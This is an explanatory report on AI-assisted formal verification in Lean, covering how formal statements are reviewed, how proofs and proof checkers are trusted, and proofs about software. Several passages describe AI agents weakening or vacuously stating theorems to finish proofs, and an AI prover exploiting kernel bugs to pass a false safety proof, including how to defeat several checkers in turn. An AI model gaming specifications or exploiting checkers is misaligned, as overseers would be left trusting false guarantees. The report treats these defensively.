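This means that for every action a, if the risk of a is greater than 1, the agent asks for approval. The engineer was thinking in percentages, but the code elsewhere defines `risk` as a probability, which is never greater than 1, so no action can meet the condition. "If p, then q" is true whenever p is false, so the theorem holds for every agent, including one that never asks for approval. The proof is very short because it only has to show that the risk can't be both at most 1 and greater than 1. Lean accepts the proof, and the theorem's list of axioms contains nothing suspicious.

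Logicians call a statement *vacuous* when its assumptions can never all be true, and AI systems do write such statements. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), a post on a software verification company's blog, describes a test in which researchers gave AI systems deliberately wrong steps to formalize. One step was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 3² × 5 = 45. One system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the wrong step became a provable theorem. The systems that were best at formalizing correct statements were also the most prone to this. In another study that the post cites, an agent got 89.5 per cent of its graduate-level statements to compile, but produced faithful ones only 60.5 per cent of the time.

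A statement that is too strong usually causes trouble during the proof. Weakening a statement makes the proof easier, so an agent told to finish a proof has a reason to do it. Shum lists several ways this happens in textbook formalization. The agent may prove only a special case, add an assumption that contains the difficult part, or prove that something exists where the book identifies exactly what it is. A weak helper lemma can hide the same problem, so Shum's reviewers also read any helper lemmas that affect the meaning of the main result.

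### How much there is to read

A reviewer usually has to read only the statement and the definitions it uses from outside Mathlib. The number of lines varies enormously:

| Theorem | Lines to read for the statement | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 1 | 13 million |
| Riemann hypothesis and related results | about 20 | 17 million |
| Classification of finite simple groups | about 5,600 | 43.1 million |
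| Hodge conjecture | over 10,000 | no proof yet |

Even a short statement can be hard to get right. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the function ζ (a complex number s for which ζ(s) = 0) has real part ½, except the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines the formal version clause by clause. Without the clause that excludes the trivial zeros, the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not ½.

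Another clause excludes s = 1, where ζ has no value. Lean requires a value at every point, and Mathlib's construction happens to produce about −0.977 there. The mathematician David Loeffler's first announced formal statement of the hypothesis lacked this clause, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, that statement would have been false. Since it isn't 0, the versions with and without the clause are equivalent. A reader could not have known this from the statement alone, because it depends on how Mathlib constructs ζ.

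The same text can also change meaning when a library changes. Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis and the shorter version that followed contain identical statements but use different versions of Mathlib. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compared them and found that the top-level definitions were the same but some lower-level ones differed. He had not formally checked that the two statements are equivalent.

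The statement of the classification of finite simple groups takes far more reading. Its logical form is simple. It says that every finite simple group belongs to one of these types: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups on at least five symbols, sixteen infinite families "of Lie type", and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The statement is long because it has to define these types, especially the sporadic groups, most of which are not in Mathlib. van Doorn's *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (2019) presented the statement in Lean years before anyone had a formal proof. The original proof covers roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

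Axiom took its definitions from Tau Ceti, the library that AI agents write and review. Buzzard reports that the file with the final statement imports over 250,000 lines from more than 900 Tau Ceti files, and that about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine the statement's meaning. As of November 2026, he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

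The statement of the Hodge conjecture proposed for Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures is even longer. Its writers had to define, among other things, the cycle class map, which relates shapes defined by equations to a more abstract description of a space.

The reading would not cost much. If a specialist read 100 lines an hour, which is only a guess, 5,600 lines would take 56 hours and 10,000 lines would take 100. At $100,000 for a 2,000-hour work-year, that would cost $2,800 and $5,000. Finding specialists who know both Lean and the subject well is harder.

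### Lean code that proves something else

Sometimes nobody has written the main claim in Lean. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced 722 papers of new results from an internal model, some with Lean proofs. Buzzard counts 290 theorems that come with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture, though Buzzard calls this an impressive achievement.

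OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published the collection while some formalizations were unfinished. Still, one theorem in eight comes with Lean code that does not prove it. Such mismatches are fairly easy to find by comparing the headline claims. Subtler differences take longer to find, and Buzzard notes that nobody has yet tested the whole collection systematically.

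### Who reviews the statements

In the Poincaré project, GPT-6 Astra wrote the 90 milestone statements in Lean and reviewed them with Claude Fable 5.1 over several rounds. Mathematicians then reviewed the statements through an online dashboard. Zhang and colleagues thank four people for reviewing the final theorem and the main intermediate statements. For each milestone, the team recorded the source, any corrections to that source, how general the result should be, and later changes to the Lean statement.

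The mathematicians checked the full version of each statement as well as the short one because Lean fills in many details that authors leave out. For example, a specification meant to ban overspending might require that an agent's budget minus its spending is at least 0. If both amounts have the type `Nat`, Lean rounds negative results up to 0, so 3 − 5 is 0 and the requirement holds however much the agent spends. Only the full version shows which type the author used.

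Zhang and colleagues also wrote the final theorem separately using only definitions from Mathlib, and used a program to confirm that their proof establishes exactly that statement. A reader who trusts Mathlib therefore doesn't need to examine the project's own definitions. Anthropic did the same for Fermat's Last Theorem, which was already stated in Mathlib. But a library would rarely contain a new specification for an AI system.

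The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem reviewed one another's statements, and Anthropic reports that this caught several false ones early. About an hour and a half before the run ended, an agent retracted its approval of a lemma. It had assumed that a certain map respected a group's operation, but the statement didn't require this, and without that requirement the lemma was false. The agent noticed the error only because another agent had objected.

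On the seventh day, an agent said that one statement might be vacuous for some values of a variable. This does no harm in an intermediate result, because any proof that uses the result must show that its assumptions hold. The final theorem's statement isn't tested this way, since no other proof depends on it, and a safety specification would normally be the final theorem.

In other projects, human review has fallen far behind. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a Lean library of research in economics and computation that had 986,391 lines in July 2026. The library covers 20 papers in full and four in part. Garg is an author of 14 of them but wrote none of the Lean code. For each paper, AI agents put the definitions and theorem statements in one short file, so that a person can compare them with the paper without reading the proofs. A dashboard shows the two versions side by side and records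 the reader's verdict. But Garg writes that people have used the dashboard only sparsely, and calls this comparison the main bottleneck.

Most of the intended users can't read Lean well enough to help. Garg gives the example of Thompson sampling, a method of choosing between options whose value is uncertain. It randomly draws a value for each option from current beliefs about that option, then picks the option with the highest draw. The Lean definition is a few lines long, and Garg admits to not knowing whether it is right. A reader who knows Mathlib would notice that the definition uses a type that covers only discrete probabilities, so it excludes beliefs that follow a bell curve. Whether that matters depends on the paper.

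AI does most of the reviewing instead. One model translates each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the paper, and another compares the translation with the original. This is a sensible test because the first model cannot just repeat what the paper claims. But Garg warns that the models writing and judging the statements may make the same mistakes. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of program specifications in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faults. At that rate, two judges with independent mistakes would both miss only one fault in sixteen, but two copies of one model would probably miss many of the same faults.

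Garg estimates that the tokens for the first 13 papers and about five unfinished ones would have cost about $16,000 at standard prices, or roughly $1,000 a paper. This excludes the human review still to be done. In a separate library, also called EconCSLib, a human expert in Lean instead writes the main definitions and statements, and AI helps with the proofs. Garg expects people to trust that library more, but it can't grow as quickly.

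### Does a proof show that the statement is right?

Nobody seems to have checked the 5,600 lines behind the classification, but Buzzard thinks there is good evidence that they are right. He writes that the strongest evidence by far is that Axiom's system proved the statement. If an error made one sporadic group's definition describe a different group, the real group would be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and no proof could exist. Most careless errors in the 26 complicated definitions would probably have this effect.

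The argument is weaker for errors that make a definition too broad. If the definition of a sporadic group included some other groups, every finite simple group would still be on the list and the theorem would be slightly easier to prove. Proving facts about the groups on the list can reveal such errors. In *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, Höhn (2026) constructs 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and eight families, and proves how many elements each group has and that it is simple. A proof that these are the same groups as Tau Ceti's would be good evidence that both sets of definitions are correct, but it would not cover the other 11 sporadic groups, including the largest, the Monster.

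Nobody has proved the Hodge conjecture, so its statement has no such support. If agents try to prove it and fail, they may have a bad definition, or the conjecture may be false or just very hard.

Buzzard's argument works for the classification because mathematicians already had strong reasons to believe it. They expected a correct formal statement to be provable and most incorrect ones not to be. But no independent literature shows that a new AI system meets its specification. The system might be unsafe, in which case it doesn't meet a correct specification and can be proved to meet only a faulty one.

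A proof is weaker evidence that a formal statement is correct when the intended claim is less likely to be true. Take a hypothetical case in which, of every 100 formal statements people write, 90 correctly express the intended claim, five contain errors that make them false, and five contain errors that make them trivially true. In mathematics, where the intended theorems are true, agents could prove the 90 correct statements and the five trivial ones. A proof therefore raises the probability that a statement is correct from 90 per cent to 90/95, or about 95 per cent. Now suppose the statements are safety specifications and only one system in five has the intended property. Agents could prove 18 of the correct statements and all five trivial ones, so a proof lowers the probability to 18/23, or about 78 per cent. With these error rates, a proof reduces confidence in the specification whenever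 fewer than half of the systems have the property.

A proof may help show whether its statement is too easy to satisfy. Axiom's agents needed 43 million lines, which suggests they found no trivial way to satisfy the statement. The proof of `asks_first`, by contrast, is a line or two long and doesn't use the agent's code. A developer should be suspicious of any safety proof that would work equally well for a different system.

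### Using cheap proofs to test specifications

When proofs are easy to produce, engineers can partly make up for the missing literature by testing a specification before relying on it. For `asks_first`, they could ask AI to prove that at least one action meets the condition. The AI would fail, but it could prove that no action does. The engineers could also describe an agent that never asks for approval and try to prove that it satisfies the specification. They would succeed, which shows that the specification is too weak. Changing the 1 to 0.01 would correct both problems.

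Artificial Wasteland tests the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in much the same way, by removing clauses and proving in Lean what goes wrong without them. Such proofs are usually short. The estimate above for the output tokens of an average theorem in the Fermat run was $10, and even at that price a hundred tests would cost about $1,000.

Attempts to prove the main claim also reveal errors, including some in the original source. An AI agent working on Shum's probability textbook found a counterexample to a theorem about splitting an integral into two parts. The theorem omitted a necessary condition that the book mentioned elsewhere. In one of Garg's papers, a strict inequality depended on the unstated assumption that certain probabilities stayed away from 0 and 1. Axiom found 34 significant problems in the published work on the classification, and many minor ones such as misprints and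 missing assumptions.

Such errors also take less work to correct when proofs take less work to write. When people wrote the proofs, a mistake in a specification could invalidate months of work. At 10:10 a.m. on the ninth day of the Fermat run, an agent found that a statement was false. By 12:54 p.m., the agents had corrected it and proved the whole branch of the proof that contained it.

This is a strong reason to write specifications early and revise them often, but tests find only the problems somebody thinks to look for. Even after the correction, `asks_first` might accept an agent that asks for approval and then acts without waiting for an answer. AI could suggest many such cases, but people would still have to decide which to allow.

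Every revision also creates more to read. Shum treats an earlier review as out of date if the statement, or anything relevant that it relies on, has changed. For a specification as long as the classification's 5,600 lines, rereading everything after each of ten revisions would take 560 hours at the rate assumed above. Reopening only the reviews that a correction affects, as Zhang and colleagues did, would avoid much of this work.

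## Checking the proof and trusting the checker

Once people agree on a formal statement, software has to confirm that the proof establishes it. This takes seconds for an ordinary Lean file. In November 2026, mathematicians needed a day of organized work to check one proof, because it was the largest ever written about a famous problem and nobody could read it. A few months earlier, people using AI had found bugs in the proof checkers.

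### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found his proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in about six weeks and released it only as Lean code. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the archive contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Alpöge chose not to publish a prose version, which ran past 250,000 pages, and wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. No referee could have reviewed such a proof in the usual way, so the Lean and Mathlib communities applied the four tests that Buzzard had set out on Xena nine days earlier.

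The first test, whether the statement is right, needed little new work because Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The archive also contains proofs of four related theorems. One is the same claim for Dirichlet L-functions, which are similar to ζ and describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

The second test is whether the code compiles. Compiling a Lean project means running all its tactics to produce the full proof expressions. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that compiling the 175,187 modules, or files, of Alpöge's archive took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine. Buzzard's own computer had run out of memory on the Fermat proof. On Xena, he recalls telling Anthropic that he could not say anything about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes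 of memory.

Compiling is also risky because it runs code written by the proof's author, which could delete files or interfere with later checks. Buzzard therefore used a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the computer. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann hypothesis archive and got identical results. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also reports that all 8,322 Mathlib files in the build matched the official ones byte for byte. This matters because someone who altered a local copy of Mathlib could change what the final theorem means without changing its text.

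The third test is whether the code proves the intended statement. A theorem called `riemannHypothesis` could state something else, for instance if its author had redefined some notation. To rule this out, Lean's developers provide a tool called comparator, which checks the theorem against a statement in a separate, trusted file. The Poincaré team made the same kind of check. The trusted file for the Riemann hypothesis imports only Mathlib, but its five short statements still bring in 51,692 definitions and theorems. A second, independently built tool made the same comparison and got the same result.

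The fourth test is whether the proof is valid. Sutherland listed the axioms behind the five theorems and found only Lean's three standard ones. He also exported the proof, writing every definition and proof expression to a 61.6-gigabyte data file that contains no executable code. Several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, then read the file and checked each step. Maier reports the compilation time and the last entry below, and the other times are from Sutherland's page. A thread is a stream of instructions that a processor can run alongside others.

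| Step | Computer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling the archive | large cloud machine | 21 hours |
| Checking with nanoda | 80 threads | 28 minutes |
| Checking with con-leche | 64 threads | 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| Checking the export with Lean's own kernel | 1 thread | unfinished on November 22 |

Lean's kernel had already accepted every module separately, so the unfinished run was a second check by the same kernel. Compiling takes much longer than checking because tactics search for each step, while a kernel only confirms the steps they found.

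All this computing was cheap. If a large cloud machine costs $10 an hour, which is a guess, one compilation cost about $210, the nanoda run about $5 and the con-leche run about 50 cents. Fifty people repeating all three would have spent around $11,000. By comparison, the output tokens of the Fermat run alone would have cost $300,000 at the price used earlier.

The checks also took expert attention, because two checkers initially failed to accept the proof for reasons other than a mistake in it, and someone had to know the tools well enough to tell. The version of con-leche that came with the latest Lean release gave no verdict on the proof because it did not support one kind of definition in it, so Sutherland had to use a newer version. Another kernel, lean4lean, stopped on five modules when it reached its default limit on the length of a calculation, and accepted them once he raised the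 limit.

### A proof 200 times shorter

On November 25, five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, written with Claude, that has the same five theorem statements. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes it as a rewriting of the original development, not a new argument. Sernau's team could therefore start from a proof they knew to be valid.

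Volunteers had already tried to shorten the original by deleting every result the final theorems do not use. Jay reports that this would have removed at most about 8 per cent of the code, and that the trimmed version never compiled. Nearly all the original code was in use, so the savings had to come from proving the same things more briefly. The volunteers also found that the final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of the proof, and the rest builds the tools for it. If that percentage is measured in lines, the final argument alone was over a million lines long, many times the length of the whole new version.

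The short version takes one to two hours to build on a machine with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, if Mathlib is already compiled. A mathematician can therefore check it on a good desktop computer, without borrowing a machine from the company whose proof is being checked. Rubinstein ran comparator on it with six kernels, and all six accepted it in a total of five hours. These short running times also make it easier to recheck the proof when someone improves a checker or finds a fault in one.

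It is less clear how much the short version helps people understand the proof. Jay estimates that its 76,000 lines would correspond to about 1,300 pages at the original's ratio of lines to pages. But the authors wrote it to be as short as possible, so each line probably needs more explanation than a line in the original. They also published an edition of about 300,000 lines with documentation and guides for human readers, which suggests that the shortest code was not the easiest to follow.

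Others have started from the structure of the argument. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides it into fourteen components. The hard part is an upper bound on certain sums over prime numbers. If ζ had a zero that violated the hypothesis, these sums would eventually exceed the bound. For the guide, Lean checked that implication separately, with the bound as an explicit assumption, so a reader can follow it without knowing how Alpöge and Claude proved the bound. Rubinstein's 265-page draft, written in the style of a conventional paper with help from several AI systems, reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen hypotheses that it does not yet prove.

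A valid proof of the right statement may be enough for a safety guarantee even if nobody understands the proof. Understanding it becomes useful when the system changes, because engineers then need to know which parts still apply. Rewriting may also do little for proofs that are long because of calculation, since the calculation still has to run.

### Bugs in the kernels

All of this relies on the checkers being correct. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Mathematicians have not settled it in almost a century. Kumar's proof contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it, but it was not valid.

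Leonardo de Moura explained in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check part of one complicated kind of definition. Lean's front end, which normally prepares code for the kernel, does make that check, so ordinary users would not have run into the problem, but Kumar's code sent the definition straight to the kernel. The fault was in the kernel's code, not in the logic it implements. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later.

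Once a kernel accepts a contradiction, it will accept any statement, including a false claim that an AI system is safe. According to the release note *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, comparator alone would not have stopped such a proof. Comparator confirms that the statement is the right one but relies on a kernel to check the proof.

An independent kernel should have caught the error. One such kernel, nanoda, did not have this bug, but a week-old version of it also accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug that its developer had just fixed. The disproof exploited both bugs. De Moura reports that Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the public report about nanoda. Breitner suggested another explanation, that AI models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's own, because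 its developer had copied that part of the design.

The Collatz bug was one of several. Six days before the Collatz fix, *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* corrected another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparator does protect against that one. AI also helped people find seven bugs in Rocq's kernel. Such bugs are not new, and Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found them in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. In 2026, people became able to find them more quickly.

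A fault outside the kernel can also produce a false theorem. To save time, a Lean proof can run a calculation in compiled code and trust the answer. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the security company Trail of Bits describes finding a function for which the compiled code and the mathematical definition gave different answers in an extreme case. The company used this mismatch to derive a contradiction, and from it a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean records each such calculation as an extra axiom, so anyone who listed the theorem's axioms would have seen the problem at once. Lean's developers fixed the underlying faults within five days.

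None of these bugs appears to have affected the major formalizations. They are still relevant to the Riemann hypothesis because some of Alpöge's code, Maier notes, skips the front end's checks, as Kumar's did. This is a legitimate way to handle a very large proof, but it left the kernels as the only safeguard, which is one reason people ran so many of them.

### When the prover is an AI

A company that has AI agents write proofs usually tells or trains them to produce something that Lean accepts. An agent that found a bug in Lean's kernel could finish its task without proving anything. Concern about this grew during 2026, but Breitner writes that he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to, and the only apparent cases were publicity stunts.

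Lean's developers still recommend precautions when checking proofs. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes between honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, and malicious ones, which are designed to mislead. It puts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group. It recommends checking these with comparator, using a sandbox and at least one external checker.

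Bugs in proof checkers are more dangerous for safety claims than for famous theorems. An agent working on a true theorem can find a valid proof, even if exploiting a bug would be quicker. If the agent's task is to prove that an unsafe system meets a correct specification, no valid proof exists, and the agent can succeed only by exploiting a bug. Agents that keep trying will therefore test checkers hardest where a wrong answer does the most harm.

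Using several checkers helps more against accidental errors than against deliberate attacks. If three independent checkers each have a 1 in 100 chance of accepting a particular mistaken proof, the chance that all three accept it is one in a million. This calculation works for accidental errors because they are not aimed at any checker. A prover that looks for bugs, however, can attack the checkers one at a time. If it takes a week to find a bug in each checker, it takes three weeks to find all three bugs, plus the time to write one proof that exploits them together. Kumar's disproof shows that such a proof is possible. Each extra checker makes the attack harder, but by much less than the simple calculation suggests.

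It is also hard to keep checkers independent. Lean4lean shared a bug with the official kernel because the two shared a design. If AI models write most new checkers, those checkers may have similar faults even when no one copies any code. Breitner counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection, but that count is a poor guide to how many different bugs an attacker would need to fool them all.

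### Checkers with their own proofs

Breitner concluded that the real solution was a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a false statement. On July 30, 2026, he asked Claude to help build a slightly different program first, which justified each of its steps in a simpler logical system based on sets. After a few weeks it could handle a large part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use, and he abandoned it.

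His next checker, con-leche, avoids that bookkeeping because its proof covers all possible inputs in advance. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof interprets Lean's types as sets. A true statement corresponds to a set with at least one element, a false statement to an empty set, and a proof to an element of its statement's set. The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts fits this interpretation, so it can't accept a proof of a false statement, which would have to be an element of an empty set.

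Even with the guarantee, con-leche executes about 30 per cent fewer instructions on Mathlib than Lean's official kernel, and it checks the whole library in about 100 seconds on eight threads. De Moura announced con-leche on October 15, eleven weeks after Breitner first described his idea to Claude. By then, Lean4lean's developer had been working for years to prove that kernel correct.

The proof of con-leche assumes that the set theory behind the interpretation is free of contradictions. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. The proof was also checked by Lean's official kernel, so a bad enough bug there could have let a faulty proof through. The risk is modest in practice, because other checkers can examine the same proof and it was not written to exploit a bug.

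The proof also covers con-leche's source code but not the compiler that turns it into a working program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and used a tool called Aeneas to prove in Lean that the translation follows the same checking procedure. The result is con-ron, which uses a different compiler. A compiler bug would have to affect both programs in the same way to get a false proof past them. Lean now comes with con-leche, con-ron and two other external kernels, and a single command checks a project with all four.

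### What the checks leave uncovered

Lean's manual lists several things that users still have to trust after following its strictest procedure. The sandbox has to be secure, comparator has to work correctly, and the trusted statement has to match what people intended. The verified checkers do not help with the first two. Rubinstein, for example, had to run comparator without its sandbox, which his university's computers do not allow, though Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same verdict.

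The size of proofs is becoming a problem too. De Moura mentions a Lean project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. He writes that the current method of checking exported proofs does not scale that far. The con-leche run on the Riemann hypothesis needed about 50 gigabytes of memory and a 61.6-gigabyte file for 17 million lines. At the same ratios, a billion lines would need about 3 terabytes of memory and a 3.6-terabyte file. Lean's developers are working on more compact files and on ways to recheck only what has changed.

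For now, checking a proof takes so little computation that a developer has little excuse for relying on only one kernel. A regulator could also keep the exported proof and recheck it whenever someone fixes a bug in a checker. Outsiders could do this for the Riemann hypothesis because everything in the statement was public. The statement of a proof about a company's software includes the software, so outsiders would need the company to give them the code, or at least a precise description they had reason to trust.

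## Proofs about the software that AI runs on

An AI model depends on a lot of ordinary software. An operating system shares out memory and processors, other programs load the model and calculate its outputs, and further code decides which files and websites an AI agent may reach. All of this consists of exact instructions, so people can prove things about it without understanding the model. Two projects from the 2000s show how much work such proofs took before AI could help.

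### seL4 and CompCert

An operating system's kernel controls the hardware and decides what every other program may do. It is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. In 2009, a team in Sydney used Isabelle to verify a small operating system kernel called seL4. According to the team's research group, Trustworthy Systems, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and the proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C. The proof is 200,000 lines long. The whole project, including design and programming, took about 25 work-years. At $100,000 per work-year, that is $2.5 million, or about $330 per verified line.

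Some of that work would not need repeating. Lin (2026), in *Paper Notes*, puts the proof effort specific to seL4 at about 11 work-years, and much of the rest went into tools and libraries. The team thought it could verify another kernel of this kind in about six work-years. But Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, cites the team's finding that it spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the kernel.

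The main theorem is *functional correctness*, which means that the C code does only what its specification allows. The specification leaves some choices open. For example, it lets the kernel run any program that is ready, while the C code picks one by a particular rule. The proof matches each step of the C code to a step the specification permits. Because the specification does not allow a crash, the kernel never crashes.

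The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes later proofs that the compiled kernel behaves as the C code specifies and that it enforces its access rules.

A faulty compiler can put errors into a correct program. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof, written in Rocq, that whenever it produces output for a valid C program, the output behaves as the program prescribes. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. In 2009 its main author, Xavier Leroy, put the effort at about three person-years and 42,000 lines. For some difficult steps, such as choosing which values to keep in the processor's fastest memory, Leroy saved work by having an unverified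 program propose an answer and a small verified program check it.

Outsiders have tested whether CompCert's proof makes a difference. The seL4 project's website quotes a study that looked for bugs in compilers by giving them randomly generated programs. After about six years of processor time, the tests had found no cases where the 2011 version of CompCert generated wrong code, but they had found such errors in every other compiler tested.

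### When the code changes

A proof about software is out of date as soon as someone changes the code. The seL4 team recorded what three changes cost during the project:

| Change to seL4 | Work on the proof |
|---|---|
| A new command that combines a few existing ones | less than a week |
| Interrupts and memory management for ARM processors | 1.5 to 2 work-years |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | about 1 work-year |

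The new command had taken one day to design and program. The reply permissions affected less than 5 per cent of the code but took far more work, because much of the proof consists of *invariants*, facts that must be true before and after every operation. Many of these described when the kernel could safely create and delete permissions, and the new feature did both in situations where the kernel never had before. The team had to change some invariants and then prove again that they all held for the whole kernel. The number of changed lines is therefore a poor predictor of the work needed to repair a proof.

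The team learned to structure its proofs so that a change would disturb as little as possible, and called this proof engineering. Langley argues that AI could make proof engineering much less important, because nobody needs to preserve an old proof if a new one is easy to produce. Langley tried this by building a program in Lean that unpacks files in Zstandard, a common compression format. Neglected proofs can become so complicated that the checker runs out of memory, but in Langley's limited tests AI models could avoid that.

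There are a few figures for how much time AI saves, but they are partly guesses about work that nobody did. A presentation from Lean (2026) describes a verification that took 27 working days with Claude handling the proof repairs. It was estimated to take five to six months without AI, or four to five times as long. The blockchain company Category Labs spent four work-weeks in July 2025 proving by hand that a model of its system never accepts a transaction whose sender can't pay the fee. It now expects that agents could do over 95 per cent of that proof, leaving about one day of human work.

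### Turning tests into theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic and the start-up Theorem published their proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Such a project would normally begin with a lot of work writing a specification for each library, but the researchers avoided most of this work by using the libraries' existing tests.

The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds random data to open-source programs and looks for crashes, a method called fuzzing. A fuzz test for a library that reads images might look like this:

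```
int test(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    parse_image(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

OSS-Fuzz runs such a test repeatedly with different values of `data`. The same few lines can also form the core of a theorem that the test finishes normally whatever `data` contains. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers converted the tests into formal statements automatically, and Claude then proved them for all inputs of up to 64 megabytes. Fuzzing could never try all of these inputs, because the number of them has over 150 million digits.

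EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for 239 tests, the compiled program exits without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a condition that a programmer writes into the code and expects to be true whenever the program reaches that point, so the proofs cover some of the programmers' expectations as well as crashes.

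Memory errors are the most serious of these failures, because an attacker can often use one to take control of a program. One example is CVE-2024-53104, a flaw in Linux. When someone plugs in a camera, Linux reads a description of the camera's video formats. It first counts the entries and reserves memory for that many, then stores them in a second pass. The two passes followed slightly different rules, so a malicious device could make Linux store more entries than it had counted and overwrite other data. Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services, translated the relevant code into Rust and proved in Lean that the first pass never counts fewer entries than the second stores, although the full theorem still depended on four unproved lemmas when the company described the work.

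Claude had to find facts like this throughout the 123 libraries and state them in terms of machine instructions. The proofs cover code compiled for RISC-V, a processor design with a simple, openly published instruction set. Working with compiled code makes the proofs longer, but a compiler bug can't invalidate them. OpenNET reports about 180 million lines of Rocq in total, 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. A typical program has 18,000 instructions and a proof of 600,000 lines, or about 33 lines per instruction. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) credits Claude with a billion lines for the same project, but that figure may include drafts and other proofs.

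At the Fermat run's 460 output tokens per line and $50 per million tokens, 600,000 lines would cost roughly $14,000 and 180 million lines roughly $4 million. The real output cost may be far lower, because proofs about machine code repeat similar steps and agents can probably generate much of the text with short programs. But the estimate leaves out the cost of everything the agents read. At $14,000 per proof, starting again for each new version of a library that released four a year would cost about $55,000 a year for every test. Developers would therefore want agents to reuse as much of the old proof as possible.

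Claude's failed attempts to prove that a program never fails were also useful, because they sometimes revealed a bug. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a memory error in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read XML data. Anthropic says some of the bugs had gone unnoticed for years.

### What "no crash" leaves out

The property Claude proved is much weaker than the functional correctness of seL4. A decompression program that always returned an empty file could still pass, because it never crashes. The guarantee also covers only the functions that a test calls, and only in the way the test calls them. An application that uses the library differently might run code that no proof covers.

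Most users don't run the verified versions of these programs, either. Anthropic acknowledges that people mostly run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. The proofs are about RISC-V and a simpler C library called musl. If the source code is the same, a proof for one processor is good evidence about another, but the theorem does not apply to the other processor because its compiled instructions are different.

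Errors that do not cause a crash can matter just as much for security. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about *logic bugs*, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work. For example, a fuzzer would not notice a website showing one customer another customer's invoices, because the site keeps running normally. Anthropic tested four ways of finding logic bugs with AI, and the simplest worked best. But proving that a program has no logic bugs requires someone to write down the rules it must follow.

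Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the format's published standard, according to OpenNET. Such standards exist for encryption, file formats and network protocols, but not for most of the code that connects an AI model to a company's other systems, which programmers usually write for that company alone.

### A whole program on an ordinary processor

A week after Anthropic's announcement, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof about a complete program on an x86 processor, the kind in most servers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports that the project started only in mid-September. People guided AI models working in Lean.

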